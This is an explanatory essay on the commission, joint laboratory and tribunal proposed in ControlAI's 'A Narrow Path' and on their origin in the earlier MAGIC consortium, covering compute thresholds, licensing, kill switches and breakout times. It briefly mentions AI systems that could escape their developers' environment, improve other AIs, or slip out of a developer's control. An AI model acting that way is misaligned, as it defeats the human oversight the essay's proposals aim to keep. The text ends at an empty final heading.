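# The international institutions proposed in ControlAI's A Narrow Path

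## What is A Narrow Path, and why does it call for international institutions?

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan for preventing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans across cognitive tasks, for at least 20 years. ControlAI, a campaign group, wrote it for policymakers and published it in October 2024, and no government has negotiated it. Its central proposal is to create three international bodies: a commission to limit AI development, a laboratory run jointly by member states, and a tribunal.

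### ControlAI and the plan's authors

Andrea Miotti founded and leads ControlAI. The Spectator, in its author's note to Miotti's *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, describes the group as a non-profit that works to keep humanity in control of advanced AI. Its campaigns have covered more than superintelligence. The hosts of *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti*, a podcast episode about the plan, noted that the group's list of things to control included deepfakes and foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses).

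*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, credits the plan to Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. Miotti, Kasten and Bilge announced it on 7 October 2024 in a forum post, *A Narrow Path*, under their usernames (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024). Later that month Miotti presented it on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024).

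In the announcement, the group claims to have found no other plan that tries to address the problem comprehensively. Narrower proposals did exist, including several of the group's own. Scholefield and colleagues list eleven proposals for international coordination, four of which came from Miotti or Bilge. The new design developed from one of those four, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) of 2023.

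### The three phases

The numbering starts at zero, so the international bodies belong to the second phase, Phase 1.

**Phase 0, Safety**, consists of laws and institutions that countries should adopt immediately. These measures would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape the environment their developers run them in. They would also require developers to keep systems within predictable bounds and to obtain a licence for models above a certain size. National regulators, independent of day-to-day politics, would enforce these rules, with powers ranging from halting a training run to dissolving a company.

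**Phase 1, Stability**, adds international institutions, whose purpose is to keep the first set of measures from collapsing.

**Phase 2, Flourishing**, is for research. Once the ban holds, ControlAI wants scientists to develop what it calls a science and metrology of intelligence, meaning ways to measure and predict how capable a system is. It also wants them to develop engineering methods that make AI safe by design. The goal is "transformative AI under human control", so the plan postpones very powerful AI rather than ruling it out. The 20 years are meant to give this research time.

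The later phases depend on Phase 0, and the more Phase 0 forbids, the harder it is to maintain. One early reader of the announcement thought the rule against AIs improving other AIs would prove either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. ControlAI answered that the rule covers only "found systems", its term for AI that developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand, and that most ordinary software would be exempt. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that developers use optimisation to make practically every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT. The exemption therefore helps ordinary programmers but does little for the companies and governments with the strongest motive to resist the rule.

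### Why national bans would not hold by themselves

ControlAI writes in the executive summary of *A Narrow Path* that the Phase 0 measures, if executed correctly, should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. But a national law reaches only the people and companies within one state's power, so every state where somebody could build superintelligence would have to pass the law and enforce it for all 20 years. ControlAI gives two reasons to doubt that states would do this unaided: geopolitical rivalry, and rogue development by states or non-state actors.

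The summary barely explains the two dangers it names, but the reasoning behind them is familiar from arms control. Suppose two rival states each ban the most advanced AI. Each gives up commercial and military advantages immediately. In return it gets safety from superintelligence, but only if the other state also holds back, which it cannot observe well. If one government suspects the other of cheating, even wrongly, its safest move looks like restarting its own programme before it falls behind. Each government also knows that the other reasons this way, so the two bans can collapse even though both governments would have preferred to keep them.

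Rogue development can happen without rivalry. A company could move its work to a country without a ban, or a government could run a secret project while enforcing its ban on everyone else. Nuclear arms control has survived some failures of this kind. The annotations to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a separate proposal from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credit the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without signing it and North Korea did so after leaving. The draft treaty treats superintelligence as different, because even one such system, built by one state outside the treaty, would be an extreme danger. ControlAI's view of the risk implies the same, so a treaty on superintelligence would have to prevent every such exception, which no arms-control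 treaty has done.

Scholefield and colleagues report three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules: states face competitive pressure from one another, harm from AI crosses borders, and the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking whether a state keeps its promises will probably require other states' help. These reasons make a good case for some kind of cooperation, but not specifically for a commission, a laboratory and a tribunal. Two of the three reviewers work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants an AI safety treaty.

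A sufficiently strong state might also try to stop everyone else by force or threat. ControlAI rejects this approach. It wants states to coordinate their response, and it refers to the dangers of a unilateral one. It also distrusts a balance of threats. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the 1983 NATO exercise that Soviet leaders feared was cover for a strike, and the Norwegian research rocket that Russian leaders briefly took for an attack in 1995. It presents the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, as the alternative that was available. The Soviet Union refused the plan and it never took effect, so the example also shows that states may reject international control.

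From the executive summary one can put together the conditions that a stable system would have to meet:

- It withstands rivalry between states.
- It withstands rogue development, whether by a government or by a private group.
- It rests on coordination and not on one state's dictate.
- It does not decay over time.

These describe success, but the summary doesn't include tests for them, such as how many states must take part or how quickly violations must be detected. The timing is also awkward, because rivalry would begin to work against the national bans as soon as the first country adopted one, while the institutions meant to contain that rivalry arrive a phase later.

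### The three bodies

The International AI Safety Commission (IASC, or "the commission") would set and supervise international limits on AI development. The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD, or "the laboratory") would do research on behalf of the member states, which would run it jointly. The International AI Tribunal (IAIT, or "the tribunal") would be a court for disputes under the treaty.

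The commission, the laboratory and the tribunal depend on one another. Under the commission's limits, each member gives up research it might otherwise have done alone, and the laboratory offers it a share in common research in return. Members will disagree about what the limits mean and who has broken them, and without a tribunal they would have to settle these disputes by bargaining or leaving. The laboratory therefore mainly addresses rivalry, while the commission mainly addresses rogue development. This is an interpretation of the design, since the executive summary refers to international institutions only in general and does not name these three.

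### Terms the proposal relies on

A **compute threshold** is a limit on AI development expressed as an amount of computation, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on a computer. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it, and the limit applies to any model whose total exceeds the threshold.

Regulators like to use training compute as a measure because more of it tends to produce a more capable model, and because they can control access to it. Computation needs physical chips from a small number of suppliers, so an authority can detect, measure and restrict its use on a large scale. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to mark general-purpose models with systemic risk, and President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶.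 Campaigners and researchers who draft treaties mostly propose lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals at 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI), 10²⁴ (Robert Trager and colleagues), 10²³ (Bilge) and 10²¹. The last is from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), in which Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Their threshold is 100,000 times lower than Biden's.

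A treaty can also contain more than one threshold. Under Bilge's earlier draft, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* uses different figures, but the draft shows how a treaty can combine a threshold with a joint laboratory.

Computation becomes a less reliable measure of capability as programmers find more efficient methods. The same capability then needs less computation, so models that would once have exceeded a fixed threshold fall below it. Miotti and Wasil therefore wanted the parties to review their threshold at least once a year, and other researchers have suggested a review every couple of months. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the computation that a model uses after training, when it works on a user's problem. One early reader thought the main flaw in *A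 Narrow Path* was that watching large data centres does not stop people from improving algorithms. A standing commission could partly address this by revising thresholds quickly, which is one of the better arguments for having one in addition to a treaty text.

An **international organisation** is a body that states create by treaty, with its own staff and organs. It has the powers its members gave it in the treaty, and it has no police of its own. The usual model in this debate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. In 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, expressed support for a similar body for AI.

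**Ratification** is the act by which a state binds itself to a treaty. A state usually signs first, which only signals that it intends to ratify, and then seeks whatever approval its constitution requires. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve. Most large treaties also set a condition for entry into force, normally a number of ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

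A state that has not joined a treaty is a **non-party**, and the treaty does not bind it. Parties can still put it at a disadvantage for staying out. Under the *Tentative Draft*, they would deny non-parties access to AI chips and the means of making them.

A **veto** is one member's power to block a decision that the others support. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has one. Vetoes encourage powerful states to join an organisation because they can block any decision they oppose, but this can also leave the organisation unable to act against them. Baruch wanted no veto over the punishment of violators, which was one of the points the Soviet Union objected to. The same dilemma applies to the **great powers** of AI, meaning here the states that can develop frontier AI on their own and resist outside pressure, chiefly the United States and China.

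### Political standing and an early check of the sources

The plan's political support is easy to overstate. ControlAI's undated page *Our Campaign* reports that 24 British MPs and officials have backed the group's statement about AI risk, and then recommends *A Narrow Path* as a potential solution. Agreeing that the risk is serious does not commit them to the commission, laboratory or tribunal that the plan proposes.

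A reader on the forum where ControlAI had announced the plan also criticized its introduction soon after publication. The reader compared four of the introduction's factual claims with their footnotes and judged that the footnotes supported two.

The first claim to fail was that AI can already be made to rival humanity. Its footnote cited a magazine article whose writer gave ChatGPT an IQ test in March 2023 and scored it at 155. The reader thought the claim was probably true but that this article could not establish it. The other claim to fail was that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars to create. ControlAI attributed this figure to "reasonable estimates" by companies and independent parties but did not cite any.

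The first reader accepted the claim that political leaders, scientists and people in the industry have acknowledged the risk of extinction, with some reservations about individual sources. A second reader was stricter about the remaining claim, that AI companies publicly treat superintelligence as a matter of "when" and not "if". One of the two sources was a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, with a notice that it did not represent the company, and both sources used hedged language such as "could arrive". If the second reader is right, only one of the four claims holds as stated.

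This was a quick check of an introduction by forum readers. The first attributed the gaps to ControlAI writing to persuade, and another participant objected that thin references do not show that a writer is careless about the truth. The institutions could be well designed even if the introduction is poorly sourced, but the gaps do affect how far a government should rely on ControlAI's word for the urgency and cost of the problem. ControlAI still uses the weakest of the four claims, the sentence about AI that can rival humanity, near the top of its campaign page without a footnote.

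## How did the design grow out of the Multinational AGI Consortium?

In 2023, Andrea Miotti wanted a single institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), to do the work that A Narrow Path divided among three bodies in 2024. MAGIC would have held the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that performs at a human level across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Between the two proposals, a policy paper gave MAGIC the powers of a regulator, and a draft treaty left its creation to later negotiation.

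### Four models from July 2023

Three months before MAGIC, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed what international bodies for AI might usefully do. The eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. They identified eight functions, ranging from safety research to control over chips, and grouped them into four model institutions:

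- A **Commission on Frontier AI** would bring experts together to agree on risks and opportunities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its models include the IAEA and the UN's civil aviation agency.
- A **Frontier AI Collaborative** would develop or buy advanced systems and give access to countries that could not build their own.
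- An **AI Safety Project** would gather researchers and computing power for safety work, on the model of the European physics laboratory CERN.

Despite its name, the commission in *A Narrow Path* corresponds to the Governance Organization in this list, not to Ho's Commission on Frontier AI, which would only advise. The joint laboratory resembles a mixture of the Collaborative and the Safety Project. Ho and colleagues thought these two would combine easily because a Collaborative would do safety research anyway. They did not suggest merging the rule-maker with the developer, and none of their four models is a court.

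Ho and colleagues thought states might accept strict regulation more readily if membership also gave them access to the Collaborative's technology. Every design that Miotti worked on later contains some form of this bargain. Ho and colleagues were less sure that it would work, because a body that shares powerful general-purpose AI with many countries may also spread its dangerous uses.

Hausenloy and Dennis, who wrote the MAGIC paper with a third co-author, had recently made a much more modest proposal. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) recommended that a UN advisory body, which could criticise companies but not stop them, argue for halting dangerous research and submit AI companies' safety plans to international scrutiny.

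### The consortium as first proposed

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) starts from the problem that auditing a finished AI system may come too late. A system can acquire dangerous abilities during training, so somebody has to monitor the training and be able to stop it. The paper concludes that the world needs one central facility for advanced AI and a ban on comparable work everywhere else. That premise alone does not justify a monopoly, since a national regulator with access to the data centre could also stop a training run. The case for a monopoly rests more on competition, which favours developers who cut corners on safety.

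They gave the consortium four characteristics: it would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

Exclusivity meant a global moratorium on outside training runs above a set amount of computation. A footnote in the paper suggested 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Many developers train their models in data centres rented from cloud-computing providers. Each member state would order the providers in its territory to refuse larger runs, and the members would verify one another's enforcement. According to the paper, this would require no new monitoring within each country, because providers already track the size of training runs for their own business. That is less convincing for a developer that owns its data centres, since no outside provider can refuse its runs.

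In the longer term, they wanted members to track advanced chips in a directory and to withhold chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from states that did not join or broke the rules. They cited an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough computing power to train a leading model. They also wanted to lower the limit as algorithms improved.

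Another footnote already describes a tiered system in which national authorities would monitor and audit training runs above a lower "Frontier Threshold" and, by default, prohibit those above a higher "Horizon Threshold".

Researchers inside the facility would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, which was OpenAI's most capable model at the time, and try to reproduce existing abilities in a design that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would build slightly more capable models; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The paper acknowledged that safer designs would probably perform worse at first and that there was little empirical evidence for them. Success could also be dangerous, because a method for getting the same abilities out of a smaller opaque model could make the largest existing models much stronger if it spread. MAGIC would therefore have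 to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

Hausenloy and colleagues therefore proposed security rules that would isolate computers from the internet, have scientists work in separate compartments, monitor their private lives, and threaten anyone who disclosed secrets with prison. They suggested a neutral site such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. They conceded that secrecy and centralisation could slow safety research, and offered a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a looser alternative.

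In return for giving up advanced AI of their own, member states would share the benefits of MAGIC's work. The MAGIC paper predicted that these would be scientific at first, such as medical discoveries made with narrow AI systems, which cost almost nothing to share with another country. Later, general-purpose systems might automate a large part of the economy, and members would have to divide the profits. This would be harder than sharing discoveries, because money given to one member is not available to the others. The paper called for a mechanism to divide the profits fairly but did not design one.

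Including every country also conflicts with keeping secrets. The MAGIC paper proposed broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research. A country could therefore give up advanced AI development without having any of its scientists work on the models that MAGIC trained. The paper argued that economic benefits and greater safety would still persuade such countries to join.

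Hausenloy and colleagues expressly did not address whether the plan was politically feasible or what laws a ban would need. They imagined that the United States and a few other countries would first impose national moratoria, which could then become the basis for a treaty. They presented MAGIC as one possible scenario and thought that other bodies, such as an auditing agency, could work alongside it. The proposal contains no voting rule, no procedure for choosing MAGIC's leaders and no way to hear complaints against it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that includes a plain-English draft treaty, says that most policy proposals on this scale stay very high-level, and that is true of MAGIC.

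### The consortium becomes a regulator

Miotti and Akash Wasil returned to the idea of the consortium in *Taking control* (2023), a set of recommendations for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023. One version is dated 30 September 2025, but its text describes the summit as a future event.

Their main addition was power over other developers. In the earlier proposal, states enforced the moratorium and MAGIC mostly did research. Miotti and Wasil wanted MAGIC to set the limits, update them, and certify the national regulators who would apply them. There would be two thresholds:

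- Below the **danger threshold**, developers could carry on as before.
- Between the danger threshold and the moratorium threshold, a developer would have to convince a certified regulator that the risk was acceptably low.
- Above the **moratorium threshold**, initially 10²⁴ FLOP, only MAGIC could develop AI.

The middle tier was a response to the voluntary safety policies that AI companies had begun to publish. Miotti and Wasil argued that these policies let a company continue until tests show that its model is dangerous, whereas companies in other high-risk industries must first show that their activity is safe. They wanted AI companies to do the same, but acknowledged that AI experts do not know how to show that a model is safe. If regulators took the requirement literally, the middle tier could amount to a second ban until somebody worked out what would count as evidence of safety.

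MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", a tested procedure for halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Officials would monitor developers, raise an alarm when risks passed an acceptable level, and order the developer or its computing provider to stop. Miotti and Wasil wanted regular drills at the national level as well. For example, a government could arrange with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

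This paper is the main source of the concentration of functions that the 2024 design undoes. MAGIC would set the moratorium threshold, certify those who enforced it, intervene in emergencies and be the only organisation allowed to exceed it. The paper also gets the threshold's effects backwards. It warns that a threshold set too low could allow AGI to emerge outside MAGIC, and that one set too high would delay safe development, but a higher threshold leaves more powerful models to outside developers.

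Under the proposal's timetable, one major country would cap training computation and build its own emergency system, then draft a treaty. Other governments would see the draft six months after the British summit, and most major AI powers would sign within twelve months of the summit. That deadline, November 2024, passed without such a treaty.

### The treaty postpones the institution

Miotti and Wasil published *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* in November 2023, having already cited a draft of it in *Taking control*. The treaty turns the two thresholds into legal obligations. Under Article II, regulation begins at the danger threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, and the ban begins at the moratorium threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in President Biden's order. The figure Scholefield and colleagues list for this treaty, 10²¹, is the danger threshold.

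The draft also prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they need. This covers systems that a compute limit alone would miss. But it is harder to enforce, because governments may disagree about whether a system has reached human level, whereas an inspector can check a compute limit by adding up operations.

The treaty's provisions for an international body are much weaker than those in the earlier papers. Article VI commits states to negotiate in good faith to create an agency, but does not require them to reach agreement. The sixth article of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar promise to negotiate on disarmament, and the nuclear powers that joined that treaty still have their weapons. If states did create the agency, it would verify compliance, study how to control very powerful systems and adjust both thresholds. It could lift the moratorium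 once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence.

Until the agency existed, states themselves would report where their large concentrations of advanced chips were, test their own emergency plans and carry out the annual threshold reviews. Suspected attempts to build highly dangerous AI would go to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. For disputes about the meaning of the treaty, Article XII provides only for negotiation or another peaceful means that the parties choose, so one state could not take another to court without the other's consent.

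Another problem with the draft is that, read literally, it would forbid the research at the center of MAGIC's work. Article II requires states to prohibit all development above the moratorium threshold and makes no exception for an international laboratory. The states could write an exception into the later agreement on the agency, but until then nobody could lawfully train the models the agency was supposed to study.

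The treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications, so it could easily start without the countries that matter. A party could leave on six months' notice if it judged that events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

### What changed in 2024

*A Narrow Path* keeps most of the functions in these texts and distributes them differently.

| | Hausenloy and colleagues | *Taking control* | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | *A Narrow Path* |
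|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who regulates? | Member states, through cloud providers | MAGIC and the national regulators it certifies | States, with a later agency to verify compliance | The commission internationally, national regulators at home |
| Who does joint research? | MAGIC | MAGIC | The later agency | The laboratory |
| Who judges disputes? | No provision | No provision | The states concerned, by negotiation or other agreed means | The tribunal |
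| Who may develop advanced AI? | Only MAGIC above the limit | MAGIC above the upper limit, approved developers between the limits | Nobody above the upper limit, regulated developers between the limits | Licensed developers within national rules, with joint work in the laboratory |

The tribunal is the most clearly new part of the design. Separating the regulator from the laboratory partly restores the first version of MAGIC, which left enforcement to states, but an international commission now supervises those states.

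Development rights also changed. David Wood, in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024), distinguishes between restricting superintelligence to one organisation in the world and pausing it everywhere until people know how to make it safe. MAGIC belongs to the first approach. Wood uses the Phase 0 rules of *A Narrow Path*, which include separate licences for training, computing facilities and applications, as an example of the second. However, *A Narrow Path* also proposes a joint laboratory, and one reader of its announcement saw the core of the plan as an international Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, which resembles MAGIC. The pause and the laboratory are compatible if the laboratory's mandate bars it from building superintelligence during the pause.

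Some of these changes have a stated reason. Miotti and his co-authors explained the falling thresholds and the burden of proof on companies, and ControlAI explains why it wants international institutions at all. But the executive summary does not mention MAGIC or explain why there should now be three bodies, so readers have to infer the reasons for the division.

The design probably separates the laboratory from the regulator to avoid a conflict of interest. An organisation that both runs the only permitted laboratory and decides what is safe has a motive to judge its own work leniently. The United States had this problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two tasks in 1974. The tribunal fills the gap that Article XII left. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, similarly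 suggested a separate political council, scientific commission, monitoring agency, joint laboratory and means of adjudication in its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024). Nothing in either text shows that one influenced the other.

Phases 0 and 1 follow the order that Hausenloy and colleagues had already wanted, with national moratoria before the treaty. *Taking control* gave that sequence a timetable. The emphasis on systems that are safe by design, now in Phase 2, also goes back to MAGIC, as does the kill switch in a sense. A reader of *A Narrow Path* complained that the plan seemed to leave the switch with computing providers and developers, who would lose money by using it. The reader suggested giving it to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it unnecessarily, but concluded that the arrangement was probably a stop-gap until controls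 built into the chips were ready.

### Does dividing the functions spread the power?

A monopoly on the most advanced AI would make MAGIC extraordinarily powerful, but Hausenloy and colleagues said little about what would happen if it abused its position. They worried instead that central control would be inefficient and that outsiders might steal the technology. The three-body design handles the risk of abuse better. The commission can restrain the laboratory as a separate body, and a state that disagrees with the commission can take the dispute to the tribunal. These checks work only if the laboratory has to obey the commission and the tribunal can hear complaints about both.

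Dividing the offices does less to limit the dangers of the technology. If only the laboratory may do the most advanced work, it will have the most capable systems in the world, even if a separate body writes its rules. A commission with inspectors and legal powers may still be unable to restrain people who control a system far more capable than anything the commission has. The division also can't protect anyone from the system itself. Wood argues against restricting superintelligence to one organisation on the grounds that even a careful developer, free from any race, could lose control of what it built.

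Political control could also remain concentrated across the three separate bodies if the same few governments chose the commissioners, paid for the laboratory and appointed the judges. The rules on appointments and votes therefore matter more here than the number of institutions.

Some later proposals add a check from outside the organisation. In *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, an international body would oversee a few secure facilities holding most of the world's computing power for advanced AI, but individual states would keep their own means of monitoring them and halting dangerous work. In extreme cases a state could intervene alone. This guards against abuse by the international body, but it also lets a state shut down the common project on mere suspicion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) separates the institutions more completely.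 It proposes national regulation, an international agency, an agreement on chips, and a joint project led by the United States and its allies. The agency would be independent of the project, but the project would give one bloc the most advanced models and leave China outside.

The monopoly may also have an advantage. Ho and colleagues thought that a shared developer might reduce the power of rival states, since none of them would fall disastrously behind. On this view, concentrating some power in an international laboratory would leave less of it concentrated in the United States or China. Whether that is a good trade depends on how far members can control the laboratory, and dividing the functions only partly helps them do so.

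### ControlAI's position since 2024

In June 2025, Apart Research, which runs short AI safety research events, hosted a ControlAI policy sprint in which participants looked for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. A reviewer of one entry, *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), agreed that countries lacked incentives to join the treaty system as set out in Phase 0. MAGIC had offered the ban and the shared benefits together, whereas ControlAI puts national bans first and the joint laboratory a phase later. ControlAI therefore asks countries to accept restrictions well before it can offer them much in return.

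Researchers outside the group also still treated the plan as current. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (July 2025) compares it with other strategies.

ControlAI's public campaign asks for less than *A Narrow Path* does, although the campaign page recommends the plan. This suggests that ControlAI has kept the plan, including its three bodies, as a longer-term proposal while it seeks wider agreement on the danger. The evidence is indirect, because ControlAI could recommend the whole plan without still supporting each institution in it. *Taking control* is dated 2025, but its text is from 2023, so the date does not show a return to MAGIC. It is unconfirmed whether ControlAI has since revised the commission, the laboratory or the tribunal.

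## What powers would the commission have?

The commission would set international limits on AI development and check that member states enforce them. It would act mostly through governments. National regulators would license developers, stop training runs and punish companies, and the commission would supervise the regulators.

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Miotti compared the commission to the IAEA. He wanted it to monitor stocks of computing power, verify that countries enforce the safety conditions of Phase 0, and make sure each country has its own licensing system. Countries would also monitor one another. Miotti did not describe the commission's internal structure, which is unconfirmed, as are the plan's threshold figures and penalties for states.

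### Who decides, and who carries it out?

| Function | The commission's role | What depends on national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Decides the international limits; the procedure for changing them is unconfirmed | Putting the limits into national law |
| Licensing | Checks that each state has a licensing system | Granting, refusing and revoking licences |
| Monitoring | Tracks computing power and verifies compliance | Collecting records from developers, data centres and cloud providers |
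| Inspection | Could send inspectors, as the IAEA does | Giving inspectors access |
| Emergency action | No confirmed power to order a shutdown | Making the developer or computing provider shut a model down |
| Penalties | Can identify a violation; no confirmed power to punish one | Punishing companies at home and sanctioning other states |

Computation is the easiest thing for the commission to check, but counting chips would not help it verify other Phase 0 conditions, such as the ban on AIs improving AIs. Miotti would not allow GPT-4 to help considerably with the development of GPT-5, for example, but he would allow a company to use AI to transcribe its developers' meetings, and Nvidia to use it to design chips. He expected companies to have internal protocols for the cases in between, and courts to settle the hardest ones. To verify compliance with the ban, somebody would have to find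 out how much of the developers' work their AI tools had done. That requires access to a company's records and staff, so the commission would probably have to rely on the national regulator.

### A training run above the limit

Suppose that a company in a member state plans a training run above the international limit. ControlAI's later campaign, the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP), gives an idea of the national rules it would face. According to ControlAI's *Designing the DIP*, the campaign applies the principles of *A Narrow Path*. In a briefing for it, ControlAI proposes three licences:

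- A **training licence** for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Applicants must submit a detailed plan for reducing risks, with a procedure for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable ones.
- A **compute licence** for cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. They must track their hardware and know who their customers are.
- An **application licence** for developers who build applications on licensed models.

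An honest company would apply for a training licence, and the national regulator would refuse it before the run began. The commission would then have nothing to do, except perhaps check the regulator's records later.

A company that wanted to hide the run would not apply for a licence. If it rented computing power, the cloud provider should notice the size of the job and report it, because the provider's licence requires it to know its customers. If the company used its own data centre, the regulator would need inspections or physical evidence. Miotti pointed out that large data centres consume a lot of energy and produce other signs that outsiders can verify. The commission could compare those signs with its records of computing power, and other governments might notice them too.

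The regulator could then halt the run, permanently revoke the company's licence, fire the team and prosecute individuals. In an emergency, a computing provider or developer "can be called upon to shutdown the model", according to a passage a reader quoted in the announcement thread for *A Narrow Path*. The passage doesn't specify who could call for the shutdown. If only the national regulator can, the commission has no way to stop a run that the regulator tolerates.

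With access to data from new kinds of chips, the commission could detect violations without waiting for the regulator to report them. Miotti described work by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others on chips that would check whether a training run is authorised and whether the developer's licence is still valid. The chips could also measure how much computation the run uses. The commission would still need a government to act on a violation, unless the chips also blocked unlicensed work and the commission controlled the licences.

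If the state refuses to stop the company, the other members have to respond. Miotti expected them to sanction countries that break the rules, but he did not specify the sanctions or who would order them. They might also take the dispute to the tribunal. The IAEA cannot force a state to comply either. Its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, as it did with North Korea in 1993, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Miotti nevertheless thought the IAEA works pretty well. He saw war as the alternative to cooperation, because one country would have to force the others to stop, and some of them have nuclear weapons.

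### How much time would the commission have?

Sanctions and negotiations take months or years, so they are useful only if a violation takes longer. Miotti therefore wanted to cap the total computing power of each data centre as well as the size of each training run. He borrowed the term **breakout time** from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state would need to make enough material for a weapon after deciding to break the rules. A company that wanted to train a forbidden model in a capped data centre would have to smuggle in more chips, and even then might need years.

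The breakout time is the number of operations needed to train a model, divided by the number that the data centre performs each second. ControlAI's licensing thresholds can serve as an example, although they are not caps. A data centre running at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a data centre would have only about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One with 100,000 would need little more than a day. These times assume that the chips run at full speed, which they don't in practice. Miotti described the cap he had in mind as "pretty high", so the breakout time might be short for a model just above the limit.

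A company could also divide the run among many data centres. Gus Docker, the podcast's host, raised this possibility, and Miotti answered that training over long distances is inefficient because the chips have to exchange information quickly. That inefficiency may not slow training enough. A hundred data centres, each running at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, would need about 12 days to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP if they lost no efficiency, and about four months if they lost nine tenths of it. The commission would therefore have to know how much computing power each country has in total and who is using it, whatever the cap on a single data centre.

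### Why thresholds have to fall

A fixed limit on training computation becomes less strict as algorithms improve, because developers need less computation to reach the same capability. A common rough estimate for language models is that the computation needed falls about threefold each year, and the research institute Epoch AI arrived at about that rate in 2024. At that rate, developers under a fixed limit could do the equivalent of three times as much training after one year and 243 times as much (3⁵) after five. Researchers call computation adjusted for these improvements effective computation. To hold capability constant over those five years, the commission would have to cut a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 4 × 10²² FLOP.

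The effective computation possible under a fixed limit depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they became twice as efficient each year, it would grow 32-fold in five years, and if they became five times as efficient each year, it would grow more than 3,000-fold. The commission would have to estimate the rate of improvement even though companies keep most of their best methods secret.

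Progress can also come in jumps. Miotti mentioned the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 finding about how to balance a model's size against the amount of its training data. Developers who applied it got much better performance from the same amount of computation. He also mentioned OpenAI's o1, which improves its answers by doing more computation when a user asks a question. A limit on training computation doesn't restrict that gain. Miotti conceded that this is a challenge for regulation based on computation, but didn't think it made such regulation useless.

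LawAI, a legal research organisation, took a similar view in its comments on a draft Californian report about frontier models. It expected that regulators would need to update their thresholds, but it defended the use of thresholds because governments in other fields also have to set cutoffs for things that vary continuously.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* provides for an annual review of the limit. With threefold progress a year, effective computation would triple between annual reviews but grow by about 20 per cent between reviews held every two months. A commission that can change the limit itself could keep up with this progress, unless the voting rules let one member block a reduction.

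Lower thresholds would also make the commission more intrusive. Docker raised with Miotti the objection that a body controlling what everyone on Earth may develop would be unacceptably authoritarian. Miotti replied that people already may not build nuclear weapons in their backyards, and that controlling a few large facilities now would avoid far more invasive surveillance later. His reply is convincing as long as dangerous training needs a large facility. But after five years of threefold annual progress, the data centre with 100 H100 chips would need about five days, instead of three years, to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. To restore the three-year delay, the commission would have to supervise anyone who owned a single H100.

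This example probably overstates how soon the problem would arise. Models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP already exist and are not superintelligent. If superintelligence needs a thousand times that much computation, the commission could ignore small facilities for about six years longer at the same rate of progress. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence needs, so the commission would have to guess at a safety margin.

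### Can the commission control better algorithms?

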